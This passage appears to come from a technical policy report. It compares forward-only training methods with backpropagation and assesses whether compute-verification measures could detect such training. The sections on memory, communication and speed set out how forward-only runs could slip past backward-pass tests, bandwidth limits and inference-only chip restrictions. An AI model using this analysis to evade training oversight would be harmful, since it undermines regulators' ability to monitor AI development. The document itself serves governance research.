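| Single network, 1,024 directions | 839 | 148 | 2.89 |
| EGGROLL, reproduced in floating point | 7,400 | 141 | 3.19 |

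SOMA leads partly because it uses the hardware better. Two small networks run faster than one large one and never have to exchange data, so SOMA made over twice as many updates in the same GPU time. After 30,000 updates each, SOMA was at 2.70 bits and the single network at 2.89, so slightly more than half of the lead remained.

Communication between GPUs probably slowed the single-network runs with more directions, which used 16 and 32 GPUs. The run with 1,024 directions per update reached the same loss as the run with 64 while testing fewer than half as many directions in total. It therefore needed less arithmetic, though not fewer GPU-hours.

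These runs are not purely forward-only, because Chaubard and colleagues use an exact derivative to train the output layer, which turns the network's last intermediate values into a probability for each byte. The slope for each output weight is the error in a predicted probability times the value that the weight multiplied, like the slope for w₂ in the two-weight network. No error signal travels to earlier layers, so a backward-pass test would miss this step as well. Using the exact derivative probably matters a good deal, because a frozen random output layer did much worse in a control experiment. The output layer is also small, with 256 possible bytes, while a typical language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens. Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the method works with a larger vocabulary.

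A version of SOMA with 256 experts, each with about 33,000 weights, reached 2.42 bits after 41,900 GPU-hours. It used about 280 times the compute of the two-expert run but improved on its result by only 0.12 bits.

### The same models trained by backpropagation

Chaubard and colleagues also trained models of the same size and type by backpropagation. The table gives losses in bits per byte on a shared validation set:

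| Number of experts | Forward-only, 50 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 50 GPU-hours | Forward-only, 100 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.06 | 1.47 | 2.93 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 1.55 | 2.63 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 3.01 | 1.71 | 2.91 | 1.70 |

At 100 GPU-hours, the best backpropagation model typically gives the right next byte a probability of 36 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the best forward-only model.

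Backpropagation improved very little between 50 and 100 GPU-hours, so it must have made nearly all its progress earlier. The 256-expert model used 41,900 GPU-hours and scored 2.47 on this validation set, still a full bit higher than the loss backpropagation reached in 50 GPU-hours. Backpropagation was therefore more than 800 times as efficient in GPU-hours, and the true ratio is unknown because no forward-only run got close to its loss. The two sets of runs used different hardware and settings, but these differences could hardly explain such a large gap.

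Dividing the model into experts helped the forward-only runs but not the backpropagation runs, where a single network did best and eight experts were 0.24 bits worse. SOMA's design thus limits what the model can learn, but it reduces the noise by enough to make up for this.

The backpropagation results also show how weak EGG's baseline was. An LSTM with 8 million weights reached 1.46 bits, compared with 3.58 for the Transformer. The two models learned from different text, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a test by Chaubard and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the text matters. When they tested their trained forward-only models on Wikipedia articles instead of FineWeb-Edu, the losses rose by about 0.4 bits. A change of text is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of two bits, though it could easily explain the difference between the two EGGROLL results, 3.40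 on MiniPile and 3.19 on FineWeb-Edu.

### Attempts with larger models

Chaubard and colleagues cite several other attempts at forward-only pre-training. Allaire and colleagues studied its difficulties in 2025 with a 20-million-weight model. They later used a method called KronZO (2026) to pre-train GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. KronZO builds its noise from the Kronecker product of smaller matrices, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies a full copy of another. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (2025), by Chaubard and Kochenderfer, applied forward-only training to a much larger single recurrent network.

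How far the loss falls for a given amount of compute matters more than the model's size, because a program can run forward passes and random updates on any model that fits in memory. Chaubard and colleagues warn that the earlier losses can't be ranked against their own, because the text and test procedures differ. Their sharding study uses much smaller models and starts from the observation that zeroth-order methods struggle to improve the loss as models grow.

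*Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) compares pure zeroth-order pre-training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on the same budget. Pure zeroth-order pre-training stalls early, while AdamW converges.

### From 8 million weights to 8 billion

A model with 8 billion weights is about 950 times larger than one with 8.44 million. On the same data, one backpropagation update takes about 950 times as much compute. A forward-only update with a fixed relative error takes about 950 squared, or 900,000, times as much.

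The single network in the sharding study tested 64 directions per update. To keep the same relative error, an 8-billion-weight model would need about 61,000 directions, or about 122,000 forward passes over the batch. Backpropagation uses the equivalent of three forward passes, so the forward-only update would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

Training an 8-billion-weight model on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP with backpropagation. A forward-only run with the same number of updates on the same text would take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Each update would still be only as accurate as those used to train the small network, which reached only 2.89 bits per byte.

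This projection could be much too pessimistic, partly because it assumes that every direction is run on the whole batch. EGGROLL tests each direction on a single sequence, which takes far less compute but adds noise, because sequences differ in difficulty and in their gradients. Given the variation between sequences that Chaubard and colleagues measured, their formula implies that the trainer would need about nine times as many directions. With 1,000 sequences per batch, testing each direction on one sequence would still cut the compute by a factor of roughly 100, to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is some 400 times as much as backpropagation. The saving applies to small models too, so it doesn't change how quickly the compute grows as models get larger.

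The effective rank could make a much larger difference. When Chaubard and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B with 70 updates, the relative squared error was about 80 million, roughly 600 times that of the single network in the sharding study, but the model still learned its task. If a model in pre-training also had only a few sharply curved directions (a low effective rank), the number of weights would matter much less.

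In the EGG experiments, the loss kept improving up to the largest population, about a million, as long as each update used enough text. If only a few thousand directions had mattered, the improvement should have stopped much earlier. But EGG is a small and unusual model, and nobody seems to have measured the effective rank of a large transformer early in pre-training.

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with less data, so an 8-billion-weight model might need fewer updates than the projection assumes. Backpropagation would also need fewer updates, so this doesn't narrow the gap between the methods.

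A trainer could instead accept noisier updates by keeping to 64 directions per update, but in the worst case this would take 950 times as many updates, so the total compute would be the same.

### Could better methods close the gap?

Liu and colleagues call zeroth-order methods underexplored. This is a fair description of pre-training in particular, where good results are scarce partly because there have been few attempts. Of the ten recent conference papers on zeroth-order methods that they review, only four train models from scratch, and none of those four accounts for how the number of loss evaluations must grow to reduce the noise. Liu and colleagues add that most training from scratch has used small networks, such as those for recognising images.

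Their main proposal, to search a subspace with r dimensions instead of all d, does not help if the subspace is random. On average, a random subspace contains only r/d of the gradient's squared length. If r is a thousandth of d, the noise relative to the remaining gradient falls by a factor of 1,000, but only a thousandth of the squared gradient remains. These effects cancel because a random direction in a random subspace is a random direction in the full space.

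The subspace is useful only if it contains more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same dimension would. In fine-tuning, a trainer can hope that a few directions matter most. In pre-training, the trainer would have to find such directions from noisy estimates and keep finding new ones as the model changes. An occasional backward pass would make this much easier, but a test based on backward passes would then detect the run.

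Structured noise has a similar limitation. EGGROLL's low-rank noise reduces the computation needed to test each direction, but not the number of directions the trainer needs. Perturbing only some of the weights reduces the noise, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing those weights takes extra computation.

SOMA's results directly test whether less noise is enough. With 256 experts, the relative variance of the updates was 118 times lower than with a single network. But at around 150 GPU-hours, the two-expert model had a lower loss than the 256-expert one, probably because experts with only 33,000 weights can't predict text very well.

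Chaubard and colleagues also tested how much training improves when four experts get separate losses, which cuts the noise fourfold, with everything else held the same. Early in training, this improved the loss by 0.05 bits over 1,000 updates. Late in training, it improved the loss by less than 0.001 bits over 10,000 updates, although the steps were also much smaller by then. A fourfold reduction may, however, be tiny compared with what pre-training needs. Even with 256 experts, the relative variance was still 268.

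Separable models avoid the quadratic growth. If a developer adds more experts of the same size, the noise for each expert stays the same and the total compute grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Training 256 experts instead of one, all of the same size, lowered the validation loss from 2.65 to 2.48 bits after about 184 hours.

But 950 separate 8-million-weight models are not equivalent to one 8-billion-weight model, because none of them can build on what the others have learned. Averaging the predictions of more experts also soon stops helping. With 256 experts to choose from, using 12 instead of 4 lowered the loss by only 0.02 bits, and using all 256 made it worse. Each expert is trained only on its own part of the text, which it went through about 700 times in the longest run. A developer could use larger experts, but the noise in each expert's updates would grow with its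 size.

Sarkar and colleagues argue instead that a developer who had run out of new text but still had spare compute could use larger populations to get more from the same text. EGG did improve with larger populations. But when the noise is small, a larger population only brings the update closer to the true gradient, which backpropagation computes exactly with one backward pass. So for an ordinary model, the extra compute gives no advantage over backpropagation. The developer would probably do better to train a larger model by backpropagation or go through the text more often. Sarkar and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this, because their baseline had no extra compute.

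Their argument is stronger for models like EGG, whose integer steps give backpropagation no useful slopes. Such models could run on simpler chips that use less energy. Sarkar and colleagues also left out momentum, the running average of past updates that most optimizers use, and expect it to speed up training. Faster arithmetic and a better optimizer could both help, but they would have to make up for a disadvantage that grows with model size.

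For large models, it may be more practical to combine the two approaches. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* proposes using forward passes to estimate the curvature of the loss, on hardware that sits idle between users' requests. An optimizer can use even a rough estimate of curvature to choose better step sizes. Sophia, an earlier optimizer that does this, halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Sophia still gets its gradient from backpropagation, so a backward-pass test would count a run of this kind as training.

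## What can forward gradients, the forward-forward algorithm and local learning rules train?

These methods train small image classifiers nearly as well as backpropagation, but they do much worse on large image collections and on language. The largest language models in a direct comparison have 124 million weights. The best alternative, which uses a separate loss at every layer, took roughly 25 times as much compute as a smaller backpropagation model that did slightly better. This method still runs short backward passes inside each layer, and forward-only pre-training seems to need far more extra compute. Across all these methods, results tend to improve as more information travels further back through the network.

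### An exact slope along a random direction

The forward-gradient method computes the exact slope of the loss along a random direction, which zeroth-order methods only estimate. The software does this by tracking how fast each intermediate value would change if the weights moved in that direction.

The two-weight network from the first section shows how, with x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3, h = 1, y = 3 and a right answer of 5. Let both weights grow at the same rate, so the direction is (1, 1):

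- h is w₁ times x, so it changes at a rate of 1 × 2 = 2.
- y is w₂ times h, and both are growing, so it changes at a rate of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.
- The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) × 7 = −28.

The direction (1, 1) gives a slope of −28, which is the sum of the true slopes, −24 and −4. Multiplying this slope by the direction gives the forward gradient, (−28, −28). The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of −20 and a forward gradient of (−20, 20). The average of the two forward gradients is (−24, −4), which is the true gradient.

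A function with many inputs and outputs has a table of slopes called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Forward-mode differentiation multiplies this table by a direction without computing the table itself, which gives a Jacobian-vector product. A loss is a single output, so its Jacobian has only one row, the gradient, and the product is a single number. Backpropagation starts from the output and computes the entire row in one backward pass. Forward mode would need one run per weight to do the same.

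Computing the slope exactly removes the error from taking a finite step, but the variance of the gradient estimate still grows with the number of weights, as it does for zeroth-order methods.

The method also takes as much arithmetic as backpropagation. In each layer, the machine multiplies the weights by the inputs, the weights by the inputs' rates of change, and the direction by the inputs. These three matrix multiplications take as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

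Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) named the forward gradient in *Gradients without Backpropagation* and tested it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Computing a forward gradient took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as a plain forward pass, compared with 2.2 to 4.4 times for backpropagation. In most tests, training with forward gradients reached backpropagation's best validation loss in about half the time, and in one test in about a fifth.

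These results provide little evidence about large networks. The biggest difference came from a run in which the noisy estimate reduced the loss more per update than the exact gradient did. Baydin and colleagues speculate that the noise helped, but both methods used the same very low learning rate, and backpropagation could probably have taken much larger steps. The tests on networks of up to 100 layers measured only running time and memory. The time advantage shrank with depth, to less than 20 per cent at 100 layers, and both methods used nearly the same amount of memory.

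### A quarter of a million losses

In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) reduced the noise in the gradient estimate by perturbing the outputs of units instead of the weights, with a separate random perturbation for each example in a batch. For a layer with p inputs and q outputs and a batch of N examples, this reduces the main term in the variance from pq + 1 to (q + 1)/N, measured in units of the average squared slope. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 100 examples, the term falls from about a million to about ten.

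They also gave different parts of the network their own losses, much as Chaubard and colleagues did with separate experts. Their largest network has four blocks of layers, divides the image into 1,024 patches, and splits the units at each patch into 64 groups. Each combination of block, patch and group has its own loss, which makes 4 × 1,024 × 64 = 262,144 losses.

The main test was ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. All the results below are for the same network, with 17 million weights.

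| Training method | Test error, per cent |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 36.8 |
| Backpropagation within each block, with local losses | 54.4 |
| Forward gradient, noise on the units, local losses | 58.4 |
| Forward gradient, noise on the weights, one loss | 97.7 |

Random guessing would give an error of 99.9 per cent, so the plain forward gradient learned almost nothing. The improved version did learn, but it still fell short of backpropagation, mostly because it trains each part of the network without regard to what the later parts need. The second row shows that stopping the error signal at the edges of the blocks added 17.6 points of error, even with exact gradients inside each block. Replacing those exact gradients with noisy estimates added only another 4.0 points, so better estimates could close less than a fifth of the gap.

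On easier tasks, local losses did little harm. The improved forward gradient had an error rate of 2.6 per cent on MNIST, against 2.4 for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, its error rate was 30.7 per cent, against 33.6 for backpropagation. But Ren and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without the usual random changes to the images, and the network trained by backpropagation memorised the training set. Modern networks trained by backpropagation have an error rate of about 5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

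Each group of hidden units receives one number, the rate at which its own loss is changing, and no error signal passes between hidden layers. The last layer instead learns from its exact derivative, as the output layer did in the pre-training runs by Chaubard and colleagues.

*Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (Fournier, Rivaud and colleagues, 2023) replaced the forward gradient's random directions with the gradient of a local loss from a small auxiliary network, which worked much better than random noise. But computing that local gradient usually takes a short backward pass through the auxiliary network, so the method reintroduces some of the backpropagation that forward gradients were meant to avoid.

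### Forward-forward learning

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes how each layer adjusts its weights to raise a quantity called its goodness on real ("positive") data and lower it on fake ("negative") data.

To train an image classifier, the program writes a label into each image, using the correct label for a positive example and a wrong one for a negative example. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), which follows Hinton's own code, defines goodness as the sum of the squared outputs of a layer's units and sets the threshold to the number of units.

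Suppose a layer has two units, with outputs of 2 and 1. Its goodness is 4 + 1 = 5, which is 3 above the threshold of 2. The layer converts this difference into a probability P that the data is real, using the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95. With x for the input to a connection, y for the output of the unit it leads to and η for the step size, the layer changes each weight by

η × (1 − P) × 2xy for positive data, and −η × P × 2xy for negative data.

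If the data was positive, the layer was nearly right and its weights barely change. If the data was negative, the weights change by about 20 times as much in the opposite direction. The formula uses only values available at the layer itself, and the update is the exact gradient of the layer's own objective, without random noise.

The layer rescales its outputs to a standard length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could get high goodness just by measuring the size of its inputs. To classify a new image, the program tries every possible label and picks the one with the highest total goodness. This takes ten forward passes for ten categories, but it would be impractical for a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, which needs another way to read out its answer.

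*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the algorithm as, in effect, training a series of networks with one hidden layer each, where fixed output weights add up the hidden layer's squared outputs. Nothing passes backwards from one layer to the one before. For each of the two kinds of data, computing the weight changes takes one forward pass and one multiplication of the same size. An update therefore takes four forward-pass equivalents, one more than backpropagation.

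*Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports Hinton's own CIFAR-10 error rates as 41 to 46 per cent for forward-forward and 37 to 39 per cent for backpropagation. The networks had only two or three hidden layers, and both error rates are high by modern standards.

### How far later versions got

Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, lists the progress since then. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59 per cent to 78 in 2024, and Chen's own method, DTG-FF, reached 91.8 in 2026. However, many of the later versions train each layer to predict the correct category, using its own small classifier, rather than to distinguish real data from fake. Some of them need no negative data and therefore no second forward pass, so the name "forward-forward" no longer fits.

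This change seems to explain most of the progress. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) tested both kinds of objective on CIFAR-10 with networks of 18, 24 and 56 layers. Backpropagation scored 95 to 96 per cent. Methods that gave each layer a classification task scored 5 to 8 points lower, while methods that kept the goodness objective scored 31 to 42 per cent.

Chen made the most careful comparison with backpropagation, training the same network with the same settings for the same number of passes through the data. DTG-FF trailed by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The gaps would be similar at equal compute, because in a separate speed test on small images DTG-FF processed 1,726 images per second and backpropagation 1,586. Chen reports each run's best test score at any point in training, which makes both methods look better than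 they are.

On artificial data labelled by a random network, DTG-FF did better against backpropagation as the number of categories grew, and led by 2 points with 50 categories. On real images, it fell further behind as the number grew. Chen's explanation is that extra categories in real data are also harder to tell apart, because they include similar animals or vehicles.

Larger images are harder still. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) report 51.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and describe this as the first successful forward-forward training on that dataset. Ren and colleagues' network reached 41.6 per cent with forward gradients and 63.2 per cent with backpropagation, although the two groups' networks differ too much for an exact comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class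 Assignment* (2026) reports 49.9 per cent and cites 61.8 per cent for conventional backpropagation.

The best image results from these methods are still improving, so Chen's conclusion that layer-by-layer training has a ceiling was premature. Chen based it on DTG-FF, which reached only 49.4 per cent on ImageNet-100, a selection of a hundred ImageNet categories. At almost the same time, *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reached about 73 per cent on the same categories, with a different network and a goodness measure that also takes account of how units vary together.

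### Local rules that send something back

The remaining local learning rules carry some information from the output towards the input, but they differ from backpropagation in what information they carry or how they carry it.

**Feedback alignment** keeps the layer-by-layer backward pass but replaces its weights with fixed random numbers. In the two-weight network, backpropagation multiplies −4 by w₂, which is 3, to get an error signal of −12 for h. Feedback alignment might multiply by a fixed 2 instead and get −8. The slope for w₁ is then −16 instead of −24, which has the wrong size but the right sign. If the fixed number were −2, the first updates to w₁ would have the wrong sign, but during training the forward weights tend to align with the fixed ones, which gives the method its name. An error signal still travels through every layer, and this takes as much arithmetic as an ordinary backward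 pass.

**Direct feedback alignment** also sends the error backwards through fixed random connections, but each layer receives it directly from the output, so all the layers can update at once.

**Target propagation** passes back desired outputs instead of slopes. A second set of weights is trained to run each layer approximately in reverse, so that it estimates which input would have produced the layer's desired output. That input becomes the target for the layer below, and each layer adjusts its weights to get closer to its own target. In *Difference Target Propagation* (2014), a small network had an error of 1.94 per cent on MNIST, against 1.86 for backpropagation, and an accuracy of 50.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 53.7. *Forward Target Propagation* (2025) gets its targets from forward passes alone, but the fully connected networks it tested had at most five hidden layers.

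**Predictive coding** has each layer predict the activity of the next. During training, the program holds the input and the correct output fixed and adjusts the activity between them in many small steps to minimise the prediction errors. Each weight then changes according to the activity and the prediction error at its two ends. Each step moves information only between neighbouring layers, but over many steps the output error spreads back through the whole network. Wu and colleagues note that, once the activity settles, the method can in principle give the same gradient as backpropagation. But the repeated steps multiply the compute, so they used a version without them, which has the same weaknesses as other local losses.

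**Equilibrium propagation** needs a network whose connections work in both directions. The network first settles into a stable state with only the input fixed. The trainer then nudges the output slightly towards the right answer and lets the network settle again. Each weight changes according to how the activity of the two units it connects differs between the two states. The effect of the nudge travels back from the output through the ordinary connections, so there is no separate backward calculation.

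**Block-wise training** uses backpropagation to compute true gradients within blocks of several layers, but doesn't pass them between blocks. In NoProp, a 2025 variation, each block learns to recover the correct label from a noisy version of it. The blocks can train independently, but each still learns by backpropagation.

Hebbian rules strengthen the connections between units that are active together, and they need no error signal. Chen reports that SoftHebb, a modern version, reached 80.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a simple classifier trained on top.

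In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested whether such rules work on large problems. According to Ren and colleagues, feedback alignment and target propagation both had errors above 90 per cent on ImageNet in those tests. Ren and colleagues got similar results in their own tests. Feedback alignment almost matched backpropagation on MNIST and was 6 points behind on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its error was 94.6 per cent, and that of direct feedback alignment was 91.2 per cent. Launay, Poli and colleagues argued in 2020 that direct feedback alignment scales to modern tasks and architectures, so results on one image network may not be conclusive.

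### Language models with a loss at every layer

Wu and colleagues also pre-trained transformers on OpenWebText using backpropagation, forward-forward with goodness, or a separate next-token loss at each layer. They report perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better.

| Weights | Training tokens | Backpropagation | A loss at every layer | Forward-forward |
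|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.14 billion | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 0.32 billion | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 0.60 billion | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 1.02 billion | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 2.48 billion | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward stopped improving as the models grew, with slightly worse perplexity at 124 million weights than at 51 million, despite more than twice as many training tokens. The smallest backpropagation model did much better than the largest forward-forward model while using less than 1/300 of the compute.

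The models with a loss at every layer kept improving, but the ratio of their perplexity to backpropagation's rose at every step, from 1.20 to 1.51. At 124 million weights, the gap is about 0.6 bits per token, or roughly 0.15 bits per byte, since a token is about four characters of English. In the forward-only pre-training runs by Chaubard and colleagues, the gap was over one bit per byte even with a much smaller model. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but the difference between the two gaps is large.

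All three methods were trained on the same number of tokens, but they did not use equal compute. In the largest model, each of the 12 layers needs its own output layer to predict the next token, with a weight for every combination of 768 values and about 50,000 tokens. These output layers raise the total from 124 million weights to 587 million, so each token takes more than four times as much arithmetic. By the usual 6ND estimate, the run took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and reached a perplexity of 42. Backpropagation reached 39 with 51 million weights and about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/25 as much. Smaller or shared output layers could reduce the extra compute, but even with only the usual single output layer, the run would take about six times as much compute as backpropagation.

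These runs were small and used a sample of only 50 million tokens, which the largest models went through about 50 times. Five data points are too few to show whether the gap would keep widening up to billions of weights.

Wu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect that depth will remain a problem for forward-forward. First, all layers change at the same time, each on its own objective, so every layer learns from inputs that keep shifting. Second, deep layers tend to represent different inputs in increasingly similar ways. Backpropagation pushes the representations of two inputs apart when they need different corrections, because it sends different errors back to the layer. A layer trained only to raise or lower its own goodness doesn't get that signal.

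The experiments are better evidence than the proofs, which rely on strong assumptions. The first proof applies only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and it gives an upper limit on the remaining error, which could be smaller in practice. The second assumes that the weights of successive layers are independent random draws, which is a poor description of a trained network.

### How far the gradient travels

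One of these experiments is especially useful for drafting a definition. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with a forward-forward objective and varied only the length of the blocks within which a gradient could flow.

| Blocks | Layers in each block | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 72.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2 |
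| 1 | 12 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 12 | 85.7 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in block length. Letting the gradient travel through all 12 layers recovered 26 of the 33 points that separate strict forward-forward from backpropagation, and switching to the ordinary objective recovered the rest. But two blocks of six layers gave most of the benefit, even though no gradient crossed more than half of the network. A developer who wanted to avoid a full backward pass would therefore have good reason to use a few long blocks, and a legal definition has to specify whether it covers them.

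The table below shows what moves backwards in each method and how the method compares with backpropagation in its largest test. Only the CIFAR-100 comparison used close to equal compute.

| Method | What moves backwards | Largest test | Result (backpropagation in brackets) | What the comparison holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward gradient, noise on the weights | Nothing | ImageNet, 17 million weights | 97.7% error (36.8%) | Network |
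| Forward gradient, noise on the units, local losses | Nothing between hidden layers | ImageNet, 17 million weights | 58.4% error (36.8%) | Network |
| Forward-forward with goodness | Nothing between layers | Language model, 124 million weights | Perplexity 258 (28) | Network size and tokens |
| A classification loss at each layer (DTG-FF) | Nothing between layers | CIFAR-100 in the matched test | 32.7% error (26.8%) | Network and passes through the data, at similar speed |
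| A next-token loss at each layer | A gradient within one layer | Language model, 124 million weights | Perplexity 42 (28) | Tokens; over four times the compute |
| Block-wise training | A gradient within one block | ImageNet, 17 million weights | 54.4% error (36.8%) | Network |
| Feedback alignment | An error, layer by layer, through fixed random connections | ImageNet, 17 million weights | 94.6% error (36.8%) | Network |
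| Direct feedback alignment | The output error, straight to each layer through fixed random connections | ImageNet, 17 million weights | 91.2% error (36.8%) | Network |
| Target propagation | Desired outputs, layer by layer | ImageNet | Over 90% error | No equal-compute comparison known |
| Predictive coding | Prediction errors, between neighbouring layers | – | – | No equal-compute comparison known |
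| Equilibrium propagation | The effect of a nudge at the output | – | – | No equal-compute comparison known |

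## What hardware do forward-only runs need, and could an inspector tell them from inference?

Forward-only training needs little more than the hardware that runs the finished model. It can take about as much memory as inference and process text at up to 91 per cent of the speed, and its workers exchange kilobytes of data rather than the gigabytes exchanged in backpropagation. Verification methods that rely on the memory, traffic or energy use of backpropagation would therefore probably miss it. Methods that compare a chip's work or a model's weights with the operator's declaration have a better chance of detecting it. These predictions are mostly inferred from how the methods work, because three recent experiments on recognising training from a chip's signals included no forward-only runs.

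### Memory

Chaubard and colleagues estimate that training OPT-30B with Adam takes about 600 GB of GPU memory for batches of eight 2,048-token sequences. Forward-only training takes about 60 GB, the size of the model's 30 billion weights at two bytes each. This is close to the 58 GB that Malladi and colleagues measured for MeZO.

A typical Adam set-up needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. For OPT-30B that comes to 480 GB. The other 120 GB or so would hold the intermediate values that the backward pass needs.

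The gap is smaller if the developer uses LoRA, which needs gradients and running averages only for the small set of added weights. Forward-only runs can also use more memory than the minimum. In one experiment, Sarkar and colleagues combined EGGROLL with Adam on a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights. The weights take 7 GB, and Adam's averages would take another 56 GB at the usual 32-bit precision.

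The random noise also takes up memory, unless the program keeps regenerating it, which takes time. Chaubard and colleagues use noise with two equally likely values, so they can store it as one bit per weight, or about 1.6 GB for a 13-billion-weight model. They reduce this to about 100 MB by generating each direction of noise one block of the model at a time, three times per update.

An inspector therefore can't rule out training because a chip has only enough memory to run the model.

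### Communication

When many GPUs train a model by backpropagation, each usually processes different data, and they average their gradients before every update. A model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion slopes, which take 16 GB at two bytes each. In EGGROLL, the workers know each other's random seeds in advance and exchange only scores. With four bytes per score, the totals are:

| Method | Data each GPU has to receive per update |
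|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 16 GB |
| ES, 30 altered copies | 120 bytes |
| ES, 1,024 altered copies | 4 KB |
| ES, 1,048,576 altered copies | 4 MB |

If the workers also had to send an eight-byte seed with each score, the ES totals would triple, but this would make no practical difference. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, 16 GB takes about 21 minutes to send and 4 KB takes a third of a millisecond, not counting latency.

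This is a problem for the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart consider promising, which would let text through but not gradients. The scores of 1,024 copies take up about as much data as a 1,000-token answer, so any limit that allows text would also allow the scores. If a model is too large for one chip, the chips that share it must still exchange intermediate values, as they do during inference.

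*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption, that training state-of-the-art systems requires high-bandwidth communication. On that basis, it proposes encrypted connections that would let a regulator verify which chips work together and, if necessary, limit how many do. The assumption is still a fair description of frontier training, since no forward-only method has produced a frontier model, but it doesn't describe post-training with ES.

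Low traffic also makes small data centres harder to exempt from monitoring. Scher and Thiergart already doubt such exemptions, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Forward-only training would make such a run easier, where the method works at all.

### Speed

EGGROLL processes text at 91 per cent of the speed the same hardware reaches in pure batch inference. This figure doesn't measure how fast the model learns. When the model has billions of weights and the population is large, plain ES processes roughly a hundredth as much text as EGGROLL in the same time.

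EGGROLL does almost the same calculation as an inference server running many LoRA versions of one model for different customers, and Sarkar and colleagues report that it runs at the same speed. Existing inference hardware therefore suits EGGROLL well, and most of its arithmetic resembles that of a service companies already sell.

The update takes arithmetic as well. With rank-one noise, adding one copy's share to the weights takes about two operations per weight, as much as running one token forwards. Each GPU runs only its own copies but has to apply the noise of the whole population. If W GPUs share the population equally and each copy processes T tokens, the update adds a fraction

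W / T

to the arithmetic of the forward passes. For 32 GPUs and 5,000 tokens per copy, this is 0.6 per cent. For 1,000 GPUs and 1,000 tokens, the update would take as much arithmetic as the forward passes. The GPUs could divide the update among themselves, but they would then have to send each other the new weights, which brings back the gigabytes of traffic.

Chaubard and colleagues point out that a forward-only update could in theory finish sooner than a backpropagation update, because its forward passes can run in parallel. It would still use more chip-hours if it tested many directions.

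### Chips made for inference

Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development should start early. Whether these chips would prevent forward-only training depends on how they are restricted. A chip with little memory, slow connections or only low-precision arithmetic would be poor at backpropagation, but it could still run forward passes and update the weights. Fixing the weights in the hardware would rule out training by any method. A chip that accepts only approved weight files would be a less drastic option and might also work, because every update produces new, unapproved weights.

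Low-precision integer hardware can be used for training as well as inference. Besides pre-training a tiny integer model, Sarkar and colleagues converted RWKV-7 models to 8-bit integers and fine-tuned them with EGGROLL. After conversion, the version with 7 billion weights solved none of the GSM8K test problems. To fine-tune it, they scored altered copies by how closely their token probabilities matched the original model's on worked solutions. The integer model gradually regained part of its ability to solve the problems, which the original model had learned by backpropagation.

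Forward-only pre-training would still not be easy to hide. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, training an 8-billion-weight model on 1 trillion tokens by backpropagation would take about 60 GPUs for a month. Forward-only training would take about 26,000 GPUs for the same period, even under the more favourable of the earlier projections (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP). An inspector could notice a data centre of that size without knowing anything about the training method. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the difficult cases, since the largest known forward-only run of this kind used 128 GPUs.

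### Recognising training from a chip's signals

The three experiments tested ways to recognise training without looking at code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report, such as power draw and memory use, taken once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to make 23.4 hours of recordings.

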